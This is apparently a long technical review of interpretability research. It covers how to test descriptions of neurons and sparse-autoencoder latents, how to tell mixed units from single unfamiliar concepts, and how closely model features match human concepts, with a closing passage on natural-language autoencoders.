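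The same problem affects interventions. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether editing latents could make a model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The partly random autoencoder scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72. However, completely freezing either set of weights lowered the score to around 0.6. Some other metrics separate trained autoencoders from random ones more clearly. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that one of its metrics, TAPAScore, falls to nearly zero for untrained autoencoders and for random activations.

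### The coffee latent that fires on coffins

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines published autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. One latent in layer 29 has the automatic description "references to coffee". The latent fires on the token "coff", which appears in both "coffeeshop" and "coffins". It doesn't fire on an ordinary passage about espresso and cappuccinos, because "coffee" is a separate token. The description therefore fails on both precision and recall.

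An intervention supported the new interpretation. Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something, which it normally completed with "coffin". When they suppressed the latent, it wrote "casket" instead. However, they used a coefficient of −20, which pushes the latent far below zero, when −1 would have switched it off. A single completion at that setting is suggestive, but a more moderate intervention on many sentences would be better evidence.

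Several other latents had misleading descriptions. One described as "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fires after "cup of", even in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone. Another supposedly detects discussions of climate change but is active on more than 96% of tokens. The description may fit its strongest activations, but it doesn't explain why the latent fires on nearly everything else. Ronge and colleagues quote a warning from Anthropic's researchers that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations".

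Interventions can also mislead. Mildly amplifying a tennis latent changed the model's answer for its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a stronger setting produced tennis. Amplifying a latent for coffee's effects on health made the model name coffee as its favourite drink at a coefficient of 5, but tea at 6 and 8. Testing only one strength could have led to the wrong conclusion about either latent. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such failures are. Ronge and colleagues also found latents that behaved as described, including a different coffee latent that responded to coffee terms in English, German and Japanese.

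### An order for the tests

The following tests are ordered roughly from least to most work. A description that fails any of the first three needs rewriting and testing again on new inputs, because it could pass on the old ones just by being fitted to them.

1. **Held-out inputs.** Write the description from one set of inputs and test it on another. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate articles for the two stages, with about 500,000 tokens in each set, and has two language models test each other's descriptions. Report precision and recall separately, and repeat the test with descriptions swapped between units. If the swapped descriptions score about as well, the score says little about the real one.

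2. **The full activation range.** Divide the unit's nonzero activations into four equal groups, from weakest to strongest, and sample inputs from each. Report recall for every group. If the description fits 95% of the inputs in the strongest group but 30% in the weakest, it explains only the unit's strong responses. When combining the groups with inactive inputs, weight each by how often it occurs.

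3. **Near-miss inputs.** Look for inputs that resemble the description but leave the unit inactive, and for inputs outside the description that might activate it. Random texts are too easy, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* explains. If a latent fires on a word only in certain contexts, random inactive texts will rarely contain that word, so they can't expose a description that leaves out the context. Texts that activate latents with similar directions are a better source. For the coffee latent, a tester could also write sentences about tea, espresso, coffins and coughing.

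4. **A random-network baseline.** Randomise the network's weights, then describe and test its units in exactly the same way. For latents, this means training a new autoencoder on the random network. Compare the original unit's score with the whole range of scores from the random network, since no random unit corresponds to it. If many random units do as well, the description may still be accurate, but its score isn't evidence of something the network learned.

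5. **An intervention.** Before changing anything, write down which outputs should change and which should stay the same. Switch the unit off, then try several strengths in both directions, using many inputs. Make changes of the same size to randomly chosen units, and for latents repeat the experiment with a partly random autoencoder. A failed prediction doesn't necessarily make the description wrong about what activates the unit, because a unit's effect on the output can differ from what it detects. In that case, the unit needs a second description for its effect.

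## Telling a mixture of concepts from one unfamiliar concept

A unit's description can fail every test because the unit responds to two unrelated concepts, or because it responds to a single concept that nobody has recognised. The best-known case is a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers long read it as a mixture caused by superposition, meaning that the network had too few units, so it represented two features with one. Cammarata once accepted this reading, but in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) he calls it an error. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he proposes that the unit detects a V shape common to cats and cars.

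Both explanations fit the same list of activating pictures. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies. By that definition, "cat faces and car fronts" is a concept like any other, and the unit is polysemantic only relative to a human vocabulary with separate terms for the two. To choose between the explanations, a researcher needs new inputs or evidence from inside the network.

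### What each explanation predicts

If the unit stores two features, a cat with its ears folded flat should still activate it, and a V-shaped neckline should not. If it detects a V, the neckline should activate it and the cat should not. Real results will be less clear-cut because a cat detector also responds a little to parts of a cat, including a pair of pointed ears, so a fairer test compares the V with other parts of a cat's face, such as the eyes.

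Gradually morphing a picture of a cat into one of a car is a weak test of whether a unit detects a mixture of the two or one unfamiliar concept present in both. The halfway picture is a poor example of a cat and of a car, and probably of the unfamiliar concept too, so the unit's output should dip under either explanation. Averaging the activations instead of the pictures is a worse test, because the result is the same whatever the unit detects. A standard sparse-autoencoder latent outputs w · h + b whenever that number is positive, where h is the layer's activations, w is a set of weights and b is a constant. If the output is 8 for a cat and 8 for a car, it must also be 8 for the average of their activations.

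The two explanations also differ in what activates the unit. The table shows invented contributions from five earlier units. Each contribution is the earlier unit's activation times the weight of its connection, and the contributions in every column add up to 8.

| Earlier unit detects | Two features: cat | Two features: car | One V: cat | One V: car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
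| Eyes | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Headlights | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Grille | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| V-shaped edges | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The contributions for cats and cars have a cosine similarity of 0.04 if the unit stores two features and 0.95 if it detects a V. Interventions on the earlier units should lead to the same conclusion. Switching off the fur and eye units would cut the mixed unit's response to cats from 8 to 1 and leave its response to cars at 8. Switching off the V-shaped edges would cut the V detector's response to both from 8 to 2.

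We learn less from switching off the unit itself, because losing its signal could harm the recognition of both animals and vehicles under either explanation. The unit sends one number through a fixed set of connections, so the next layer receives the same signal from it whether a cat or a car caused the response. Under superposition, we would more specifically expect later units to combine this unit with others to recover "car" on its own.

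### Clustering the inputs

The usual way to split a unit is to sort its activating inputs into groups and describe each group. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do this for language models in three steps:

1. They rank text excerpts by the unit's average activation and sample 1,000 from the top 1%, spread evenly over that range.
2. A second model turns each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, and k-means clustering sorts the vectors into five groups.
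3. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model, reads the 20 excerpts with the highest activations in each group and describes what they share.

PRISM then measures how similar the five descriptions are to one another by averaging the cosine similarity of all pairs. A low score means the descriptions vary widely.

The descriptions often varied widely. OpenAI had listed one neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it included "indefinite articles" as well as numbers and periods of time. Across GPT-2 XL, the descriptions ranged from positive experiences and legal affairs to dates and structured data. Some combined a grammatical form with a subject, such as quantities in recipes. The similarity scores did not consistently rise or fall with depth. In every layer tested, latents from Gemma Scope, a published set of sparse autoencoders, had the most uniform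 descriptions.

These results don't show that the units are mixtures. K-means always returns five groups, just as Network Dissection always returns a best match. The groups depend on what the texts are about, so a unit that detects one unusual pattern in five kinds of text would get five different descriptions. Even the neuron in layer 47 may be less mixed than it looks, because phrases like "a dozen" and "a week" contain both an indefinite article and a quantity.

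The descriptions' accuracy is another reason for caution. Kopf and colleagues measured it with CoSy's AUC, adapted to text. For GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the single descriptions written by GPT-4. But taking the best of five attempts favors the first score, and the average over all five was 0.65. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the best description averaged 0.71 and all five together averaged 0.52, barely above chance. Many of the groups may therefore not correspond to anything the unit detects.

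Seven people also labelled the groups for eight units and rated how well the labels belonged together. Their ratings largely agreed with PRISM's scores (0.40 and 0.38 for one varied GPT-2 XL neuron). This agreement confirms that PRISM measures how different the descriptions seem to people, but it can't rule out a single unfamiliar concept, because the raters relied on familiar categories too.

*NeuronScope* clusters pieces of an explanation instead of texts. One language model writes a broad explanation that keeps every plausible cue, another breaks it into single conditions, and a clustering step merges conditions with similar meanings. The revision step then works on each cluster separately. Neurons averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, but only about 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Revision could not change these counts because the clusters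 were already fixed, so the counts depend heavily on how finely the second model divides the first explanation.

A comparison with chance at least guards against mistaking noise for separate groups. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) multiply three scores, each calibrated separately against chance. The scores measure how cleanly a unit's top images separate into groups, how well the groups match labelled categories, and how different the groups are according to CLIP. In a ResNet-50, later layers scored much higher than early ones. Two of the three scores depend on categories that people have labelled or CLIP has learned, so a high index shows that the groups have different familiar names, as cats and cars do, but not whether a single unfamiliar concept covers them.

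Some neurons do look like true mixtures. *DUNE* (2026) describes a language-model neuron that was labeled "mathematical limits and infinity" but also fired on a passage about a chicken-and-waffle restaurant. After dividing the neuron into subunits, DUNE produced separate descriptions for sounds of distress, sports statistics, measurements, copyright notices and definitions in computer code. Several of these involve numbers, but sounds of distress don't, so the concept of number wouldn't cover them all.

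In other cases the shared pattern is so simple that a clustering method based on meaning misses it. A neuron that fires on the word "bank" would respond to texts about rivers and texts about money. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (2026) looked for such neurons in GPT-2, identifying them only by the word that activates them. About 67% of them responded regardless of the word's meaning, and only 0.1% responded clearly more to one sense. A classifier trained on the activations of the 67% group identified the word 85% of the time but its sense only 42% of the time, which is near chance. These neurons detect a single written form, although standard measures count them as polysemantic.

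### Separating the upstream circuits

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) groups inputs by how they activate a unit instead of by what they show. For each of a unit's top images, it estimates how much every unit in an earlier layer contributed to the response, as in the table of invented contributions. It then clusters the images by these contributions and treats each cluster as a separate "virtual" unit with its own set of connections, or circuit. Two images that look unrelated can fall into the same cluster if the network processes them the same way.

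*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lists some of the ResNet-50 units that Dreyer and colleagues examined. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to hedge mazes and toy terriers. A third responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Clock faces and combination locks are both round dials with marks around the edge, so this unit may respond to that pattern and to something else. If so, the circuits for clocks and locks should largely overlap, and the circuit for birds should differ.

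However, a unit fed by separate circuits can still represent a single concept. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, describes units in InceptionV1 that detect a dog's head whichever way it faces. One chain of earlier units detects heads facing left, another detects heads facing right, and the two meet in a single unit. PURE could reasonably split that unit in two, but "dog's head" would still be the right description. Someone with no concept of a dog might conclude that the unit was a mixture.

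A mixture can also be mistaken for a single concept. Almost all images activate the same early edge detectors, so the contributions from a very early layer can look similar even for unrelated inputs. The comparison is most useful in a layer close enough to the unit for the layer's parts to be specific, and a shared contribution should be larger than the one found for random images.

### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curve detectors

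A sparse autoencoder splits the activations of a whole layer, rather than a single unit, into latents. If a unit mixes a cat feature and a car feature, one latent should be active when a cat activates the unit and a different latent when a car does. But an autoencoder with more latents can also split a single concept into finer ones, so finding two latents is weak evidence that the unit mixes two concepts. A better test is whether a new latent matches something researchers had reason to expect before they trained the autoencoder.

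The curve detectors of InceptionV1 provide such a test. These early-layer units respond to curved lines, each preferring a particular orientation. Together they should cover every orientation, as the high-low frequency detectors do, but researchers who examined single neurons had found gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on these layers and found additional curve detectors that fill gaps. The same autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons into parts that were easier to interpret.

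The gaps make this more convincing than an ordinary collection of clean-looking latents, because the known detectors implied what shape the missing ones should respond to and roughly at what angles. A direct test is to rotate a drawn curve in small steps, record each latent's activation, and check that it peaks at an angle where the neurons respond weakly.

An autoencoder could also build a latent for a curve angle that has no separate feature in the network. A curve halfway between two known orientations may partly activate the detectors on either side, and the autoencoder could add them together. To tell whether the network has a feature for that angle, a researcher would have to check whether later units use the combination. The results for polysemantic neurons need the same check, because splitting a neuron into clean parts doesn't prove that the network uses them separately.

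### The argument that most units do one thing

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers took a few early examples of superposition too seriously. *Zoom In* introduced the idea with a circuit that seemed to spread a car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. He and Olah assumed that later units read the car feature from that combination. Cammarata now reports that "nothing reads that combination" and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

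Cammarata has also retrained InceptionV1. Almost no neuron in the original network's last layer was easy to interpret. He says that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret in a version with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated features for lack of room, smaller versions should contain more strange mixtures. Instead, he found that they had broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several specific ones. This is his strongest evidence about vision models, although it depends on judging which neurons are "easily interpretable".

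He offers a preliminary audit of one language model, Qwen3-32B, in which he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron with one job when positive and a different one when negative would therefore count as two poles with one job each.

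Cammarata thinks most of the remaining variety comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to related cases as it learns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it a mixture. He also describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose seemingly unrelated activations often came just before the word "boat". The tool had missed the connection because it used only earlier text.

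These examples make arbitrary packing less likely, but they also loosen the meaning of "one job". A chain of neighbouring steps can connect nearly any two things, so a neuron's history of growth shows how it acquired its responses, but not that they now have anything in common. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and accepts that the percentages depend on the threshold. Other researchers were harsher. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

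A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more systematic evidence. It traces the earlier neurons that cause each activation and the later neurons that use it, then groups activations with similar circuits into modes. In the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, though some were still polysemantic. A judge model using the descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison passages were random texts, which rarely include near misses.

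Most of this concerns strong activations. Tigges and colleagues could remove the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step while raising the model's error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest, so a large model's predictions would not be easy to trace even if its neurons were clean.

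*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studies what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for questions about a password-cracking program and about the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, since the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John. An automated description of the neuron's inputs never mentions the name. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's view as it applies to a neuron's output, but a neuron that always adds "John" may still have several unrelated triggers.

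Superposition may occur in the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads and adds to, rather than in the neurons. Linsefors (2026) expects this in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, mainly because she thinks superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, latents trained on the residual stream could separate real mixtures even though most neurons do one thing.

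### A feature with a formula and no everyday name

Modular addition shows how a single feature can look arbitrary. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 60 + 82 is 142, so the answer is 29.

Suppose that a unit in such a network outputs

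cos(2π × 35(a + b) / 113)

where a and b are the two numbers. Its output is highest when the answer is 0, followed by 42 and 71, then 29 and 84, then 13 and 100. All seven give an output above 0.98, but an answer of 43 gives −0.42. No category of numbers fits that list, and a clustering method would probably return several meaningless groups. The formula explains it at once. Multiplying 42 by 35 gives 1,470, which is one more than 13 × 113, so the wave has completed 13 full turns and is almost back where it started.

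The network's internal calculations support the formula. Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies. With w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number that sets the frequency, it can then use the identity

cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

Most neurons contain a blend of waves at one frequency, and the next set of weights combines them into the cosine and sine of w(a + b), where w is the frequency. For each answer c, the network adds up terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)). Every term equals 1, its maximum, when c is correct, while wrong answers score lower at some frequencies. Removing the main frequencies damaged the network's performance, as this account predicts.

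Intermediate inputs are easy to choose here because the formula gives an output for every pair of numbers. The upstream evidence is harder to interpret. The cosine and sine products are both needed to give the sum, but they arrive as separate terms, so someone who found two sets of contributions might mistake the result for a mixture.

Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small changes in a network's design or starting weights could change the algorithm it learned for the same task. They use the name Clock for the method that Nanda and colleagues found, because it adds angles like the hands of a clock. In the Pizza method, the network places a and b on a circle and uses the point halfway between them. The point's direction depends on a + b, but its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|.

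This difference can be tested with 20 + 22 and 49 + 106, which both give the answer 42. At the lowest frequency (k = 1), the halfway point between 20 and 22 is 0.998 of the way from the centre to the edge, while the one between 49 and 106 is only 0.014 of the way. A Clock network should respond equally to both pairs. A Pizza network's signal at this frequency should almost disappear for the second pair, so the answer must come from the other frequencies. Because two networks can give the same correct answers and still need different descriptions of their units, a formula that fits one network needs to be tested again on another.

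### A decision procedure

Before splitting a unit, it helps to write down the best single explanation for its responses, such as a shape, a written form, a likely next word or a formula. People easily invent links after seeing the examples, so the explanation must also predict how the unit responds to new inputs. For instance, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions vision units that fire on "poetry" and "dice". Such a unit might be detecting small dark marks on a pale background, which a page of verse and a die can share. If so, it should also fire on a domino, but not on a die with pale spots on a dark background.

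The next step is to test the proposed pattern on inputs that contain none of the familiar things, and to test the familiar things without the pattern. Researchers can then compare the upstream contributions for each group of inputs and switch off the ones that seem responsible. The two kinds of evidence can combine in four ways.

| Does the pattern activate the unit by itself? | Upstream causes | Most likely explanation |
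|---|---|---|
| Yes | Mostly the same | One concept, with or without a name |
| Yes | Different | One concept that the network detects in several ways, like dogs' heads |
| No | Mostly the same | One concept, but the proposed pattern is wrong |
| No | Different | A mixture |

A unit that looks like a mixture needs one more check, because it may respond to a single pattern that nobody has thought of. Each part should have a description that passes the usual tests on its own, and switching off that part's upstream causes should leave the other parts almost unchanged. If later units combine this unit with others to tell the parts apart, a mixture is more likely. If they use it the same way whatever triggered it, as with "John", the explanation should describe the output separately and list the different triggers.

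For some units, it will remain unclear whether they represent one concept or a mixture. For example, a neuron whose responses expanded from "iy" to "do it yourself" developed through connected steps, but no single pattern covers all its current inputs. Whether it represents one concept depends partly on how "concept" is defined. The answer may also differ between strong and weak activations, so any classification should include the activation range it applies to.

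A unit may also make sense only in combination with others. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one latent fires on both tigers and cars, and two others also fire on tigers. An input that activates all three may be a tiger, even though the shared latent has no good description of its own. Splitting that latent into "tiger" and "car" would give readable labels but could miss its role in ruling out everything that is neither.

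## Measuring how closely model features match human concepts

Whether a feature matches a human concept depends on what counts as a feature, which concepts it is compared with, and how close the match has to be. Published figures differ on all three. Two earlier figures are the 0.6% of GPT-2 XL neurons with high-scoring descriptions and the 25% of image-network units for which LINE's language model wrote the winning label. Neither estimates how many units detect something people have no concept for, nor does the share of units that Network Dissection leaves unlabelled.

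Work from 2026 addresses the question more directly, but its headline figures range from 5% to 96%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

### Concepts as sets of inputs

Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to (its extension), rather than as an abstract entity that exists independently of its instances. They chose this view because researchers already interpret latents by looking at the inputs that activate them.

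A latent also has an extension, the set of inputs on which its activation is above zero, so it can be checked against a concept by comparing the two sets. Suppose a concept applies to 100 of 10,000 inputs and a latent fires on 120, of which 90 belong to the concept. The latent misses 10 of the concept's inputs and fires on 30 inputs outside it. Its F1 score is 2 × 90/(100 + 120), or about 0.82.

Whether a latent looks polysemantic then depends on the human vocabulary, as with the unit for cats and cars. The drawback is that even a thousand tokens picked at random count as a concept. The comparison can measure how far a latent is from a human concept, but it can't show whether the latent detects something else coherent.

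Zhang and colleagues' framework includes looser and stricter standards of match. The loosest is detection, which only requires the latent to fire on every input in the concept, so a latent that is always on would pass. Separation also requires the latent to stay off for every other input in the data, but a latent that separates a concept in one dataset can still fail on a new kind of input. Approximation extends the comparison to all possible activations, including those that never occur in the data.

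Some latents match human concepts poorly because of geometry. A standard latent fires when w · h + b is positive, so its boundary is flat. It can separate a concept only if all of the concept's inputs lie on one side of a flat boundary and all other inputs lie on the other, which is impossible for a concept surrounded by others. Several latents can together pick out a concept that each matches poorly alone. In a two-dimensional simulation, the best F1 for a surrounded concept was 0.405 with one latent and 0.887 with seven that all had to fire together. With photographs of tench, a kind of fish, five latents raised the F1 from 0.446 to 0.768.

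### Twenty-six letters in 36 autoencoders

In a test on a language model, Zhang and colleagues used the first letters of tokens as concepts, because each one applies to an exact set of tokens. The inputs were 168,964 tokens from the vocabulary of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each token consisted only of English letters, sometimes with a leading space, and followed two lines of examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T". They took the activations from the residual stream after layer 12. The 36 sparse autoencoders varied in type, sparsity and size, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents.

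For each autoencoder and letter, they considered the latents that fire on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter, and took the one that fires on the fewest tokens overall. It counted as a close match if at least 70% of the tokens it fires on begin with the letter. Only 5% of the 936 autoencoder-letter pairs had a close match. The rate was 9% for Top-K autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input, and 2% for the standard type. Choosing the latent with the highest F1 instead also gave 5%, so the rule for picking the latent doesn't explain the low figure.

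Most of the latents were too broad. In 55% of pairs, the latent covered almost all of its letter (a median of 97%) and no other whole letter, but it fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as begin with that letter. If 1,000 tokens began with the letter, such a latent would fire on 2,700 tokens, including 970 of those 1,000, for a recall of 0.97 and a precision of only 0.36. If the standard requires only that a latent cover its own letter and no other, 61% of pairs pass instead of 5%, with the same latents.

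The latent for b, for example, also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". Each letter's latent fires on 25–90% of the tokens that have the letter in second place but not first, and on only 3–27% of those that have it in neither place. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latents detect something like "the letter near the start". That seems roughly right, but position may be only part of the pattern, because the b comes fourth in "getBean" and fifth in "listBox", and in both it begins a new word inside the token. The latent for b also misses Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber", probably because the model encodes their first letter weakly.

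No short description fitted well. Zhang and colleagues showed Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model, 30 tokens that activate a latent and 30 that don't, and asked for a rule of at most 20 words. The rule for b scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 was only 0.55 on the whole test vocabulary. The held-out sample had a fixed number of tokens from each group, so it favoured broad rules, as other balanced test sets do. Simple alternatives such as "contains the letter" and "the letter is among the first two" did about as badly on the whole vocabulary.

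A linear probe on the same activations classified the first letter correctly 95.8% of the time, so these results don't show that Gemma lacks the concept of a first letter. The information is present, but the autoencoders divide it up differently. In one of them, the latent for "s near the start" did not activate on 682 test tokens that begin with s. Of these, 306 instead activated a latent for the sequence "st", which also fires on "estanding". The two latents overlap, but neither contains the other, so they don't form the hierarchy that a person would expect.

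The divisions also depend on settings that researchers choose. Zhang and colleagues studied Top-K autoencoders with 65,000 latents. For each letter, they took the most closely aligned latent and counted how many letters it mostly covered. The average was 0.3 letters with 40 latents active per token and 8.9 with 640. The model was the same in both cases, but someone who studied only the denser autoencoder would think the model's features were highly polysemantic.

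Another way to measure the match is to start from the latents instead of the letters. Haiku found a rule for 79% of randomly chosen latents, but only 26% had a rule that passed a test on new tokens. The other 74% may still include latents that match familiar concepts, because every input was a single token in a spelling exercise, and a latent that responds to sarcasm or legal argument had almost nothing to respond to.

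Zhang and colleagues examined 120 pairs of latents that fired together at least five times as often as expected by chance. For 31% of the pairs, a short rule described the shared tokens well. In one pair, one latent fired on forms of "add" and the other on verbs for arranging and sorting. They overlapped on a clean set of verbs meaning add, insert, attach, remove or delete. A few overlaps had no describable pattern, even where the two latents fired together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

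Agreement was somewhat better for meaning than for spelling. In 40 cases, a broader latent also fired on most of the tokens where a narrower latent fired, while still firing on fewer than 1% of tokens overall. In 70% of these cases, the narrower concept was a kind of the broader one, as with Reuters and CNN under news media.

Nobody disputes which tokens begin with b, so vague labels can't explain the mismatch in a spelling task. But a language model receives each token whole and seldom has to name its first letter, so it may represent letters less neatly than concepts it uses constantly. The study also covers only one layer of one small model. Its 5% figure is good evidence that a latent can look like a human concept and still activate on a different set of inputs, but we can't infer much from it about how often this happens with other concepts.

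### Written descriptions of monkey neurons

Longer descriptions and a looser standard make it possible to describe most neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) studied two areas of the macaque brain: V1, where visual processing in the cortex begins, and V4, an intermediate stage.

The researchers tested the descriptions on "digital twins", networks trained to predict how each recorded neuron responds to a picture. The twins ranked 1.2 million photographs by each neuron's predicted response. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a language model, read detailed captions of the top 15 and described what they shared. An image generator then drew new pictures from the description, and a search rotated, shifted and resized them to find the strongest predicted response. For neurons active enough at rest to show suppression, the researchers did the same with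 the 15 photographs with the weakest predicted responses.

A description passed if its best picture reached the top 5% of predicted responses to the photographs, or the bottom 5% for suppression. As a control, random photographs went through the same search.

| Area | What the description covers | Neurons | Passed with drawn pictures | Passed with random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | What excites the neuron | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
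| V4 | What suppresses it | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1 | What excites the neuron | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | What suppresses it | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The gap between the last two columns shows that the descriptions contained information about each neuron. Most descriptions also passed a stricter test, in which pictures of what excites a neuron had to reach the top 1%. The pictures did so for 84.4% of V4 neurons and 80.6% of V1 neurons, while random photographs almost never did.

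However, this test measures whether a description is enough to produce one picture that strongly activates the unit, which is much weaker than showing that the description and the unit pick out the same images. The top 5% of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000 photographs, so a picture can pass while activating the unit far less than the 15 photographs the description was based on. The test also doesn't measure recall, and CoSy largely doesn't either.

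The vocabulary was also broad. The instructions asked for concrete visual terms, such as "a glossy, dark spherical form with a bright specular highlight" instead of "an eye", and descriptions could also cover size, position and colour. Many of these neurons might still have no good match on a list of single words.

Selection also raised the figures. Lad and colleagues kept only neurons whose responses the twins predicted well, which were 84% of those recorded in V1 but only 52% in V4. The V4 neurons that passed the main test are therefore about half of all those recorded there. Lad and colleagues did not show the new pictures to the monkeys. The photographs came from ImageNet, which was also used to train the image network inside the V4 twin, so some descriptions may fit that network better than they fit the brain. The random photographs control for part of this bias, but Lad and colleagues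 accept that the results may not extend to other kinds of image.

Neuroscientists have long described V1 neurons with Gabor functions, formulas for striped patches of a given angle and spacing, so the weak result for suppression in V1 doesn't mean that the area is poorly understood. Words convey angle and spacing only roughly, and an image generator may not draw them accurately even from an exact prompt. Lad and colleagues also suggest that too many different things suppress a V1 neuron for one description to cover.

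They also checked whether neurons with similar responses had similar descriptions. In V4, similarity between responses correlated at 0.52 with similarity between the top images, but only at 0.36 with similarity between the written descriptions. In V1, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.23. The descriptions therefore lost much of what distinguishes one neuron from another, even though nearly every description of what excites a neuron passed its own test.

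These results don't predict how well a language model's features can be described, because a macaque's visual system resembles ours and the pictures showed familiar things. The study is more useful for showing that descriptions can leave out a good deal even when the figure is above 90%.

### Turning an activation into text and back

Researchers can also describe a whole activation without first dividing it into units. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done at Anthropic with two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation from the residual stream and writes a text of up to about 500 tokens. The second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards texts that lead to accurate reconstructions.

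The score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h is the real activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives a squared error of 10 and the text brings it down to 3, the score is 0.7.

Both copies first learned from summaries written by another model, which typically brought the score to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8 for the three Claude models studied. Neither the recovered part nor the lost part is evidence that human language can express 60–80% of what an activation contains.

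The recovered part could include a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which is fairly strong evidence against a code in these models. But the risk is real, because in some early runs without the initial summaries, the texts became garbled while the score kept rising.

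Quotation is harder to rule out. The texts sometimes repeat sentences from the model's input word for word, and the second copy has the same early layers as the model under study. When the second copy processes a quoted sentence, it may recompute many of the same features, including any that nobody could describe. The text would then let the second copy reproduce the activation without describing it.

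The texts also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones did. But deleting false statements related to the topic did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones, so a false statement can evidently help to reconstruct an activation.

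Much of the loss may reflect incomplete training. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, a day and a half of reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71, and the limits of human language can't explain the loss that training removed. The 500-token limit also restricts what a text can hold, and both copies make mistakes. Some information may be impossible to express in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a planted backdoor might be unable to describe its trigger even though other methods can detect it. They don't know how much information is of this kind.

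Variance is also an imperfect measure of content. On one classification test, explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations improved from 83% to 86% over training, a small gain compared with the rise in reconstruction.

### The share of activity tied to later words

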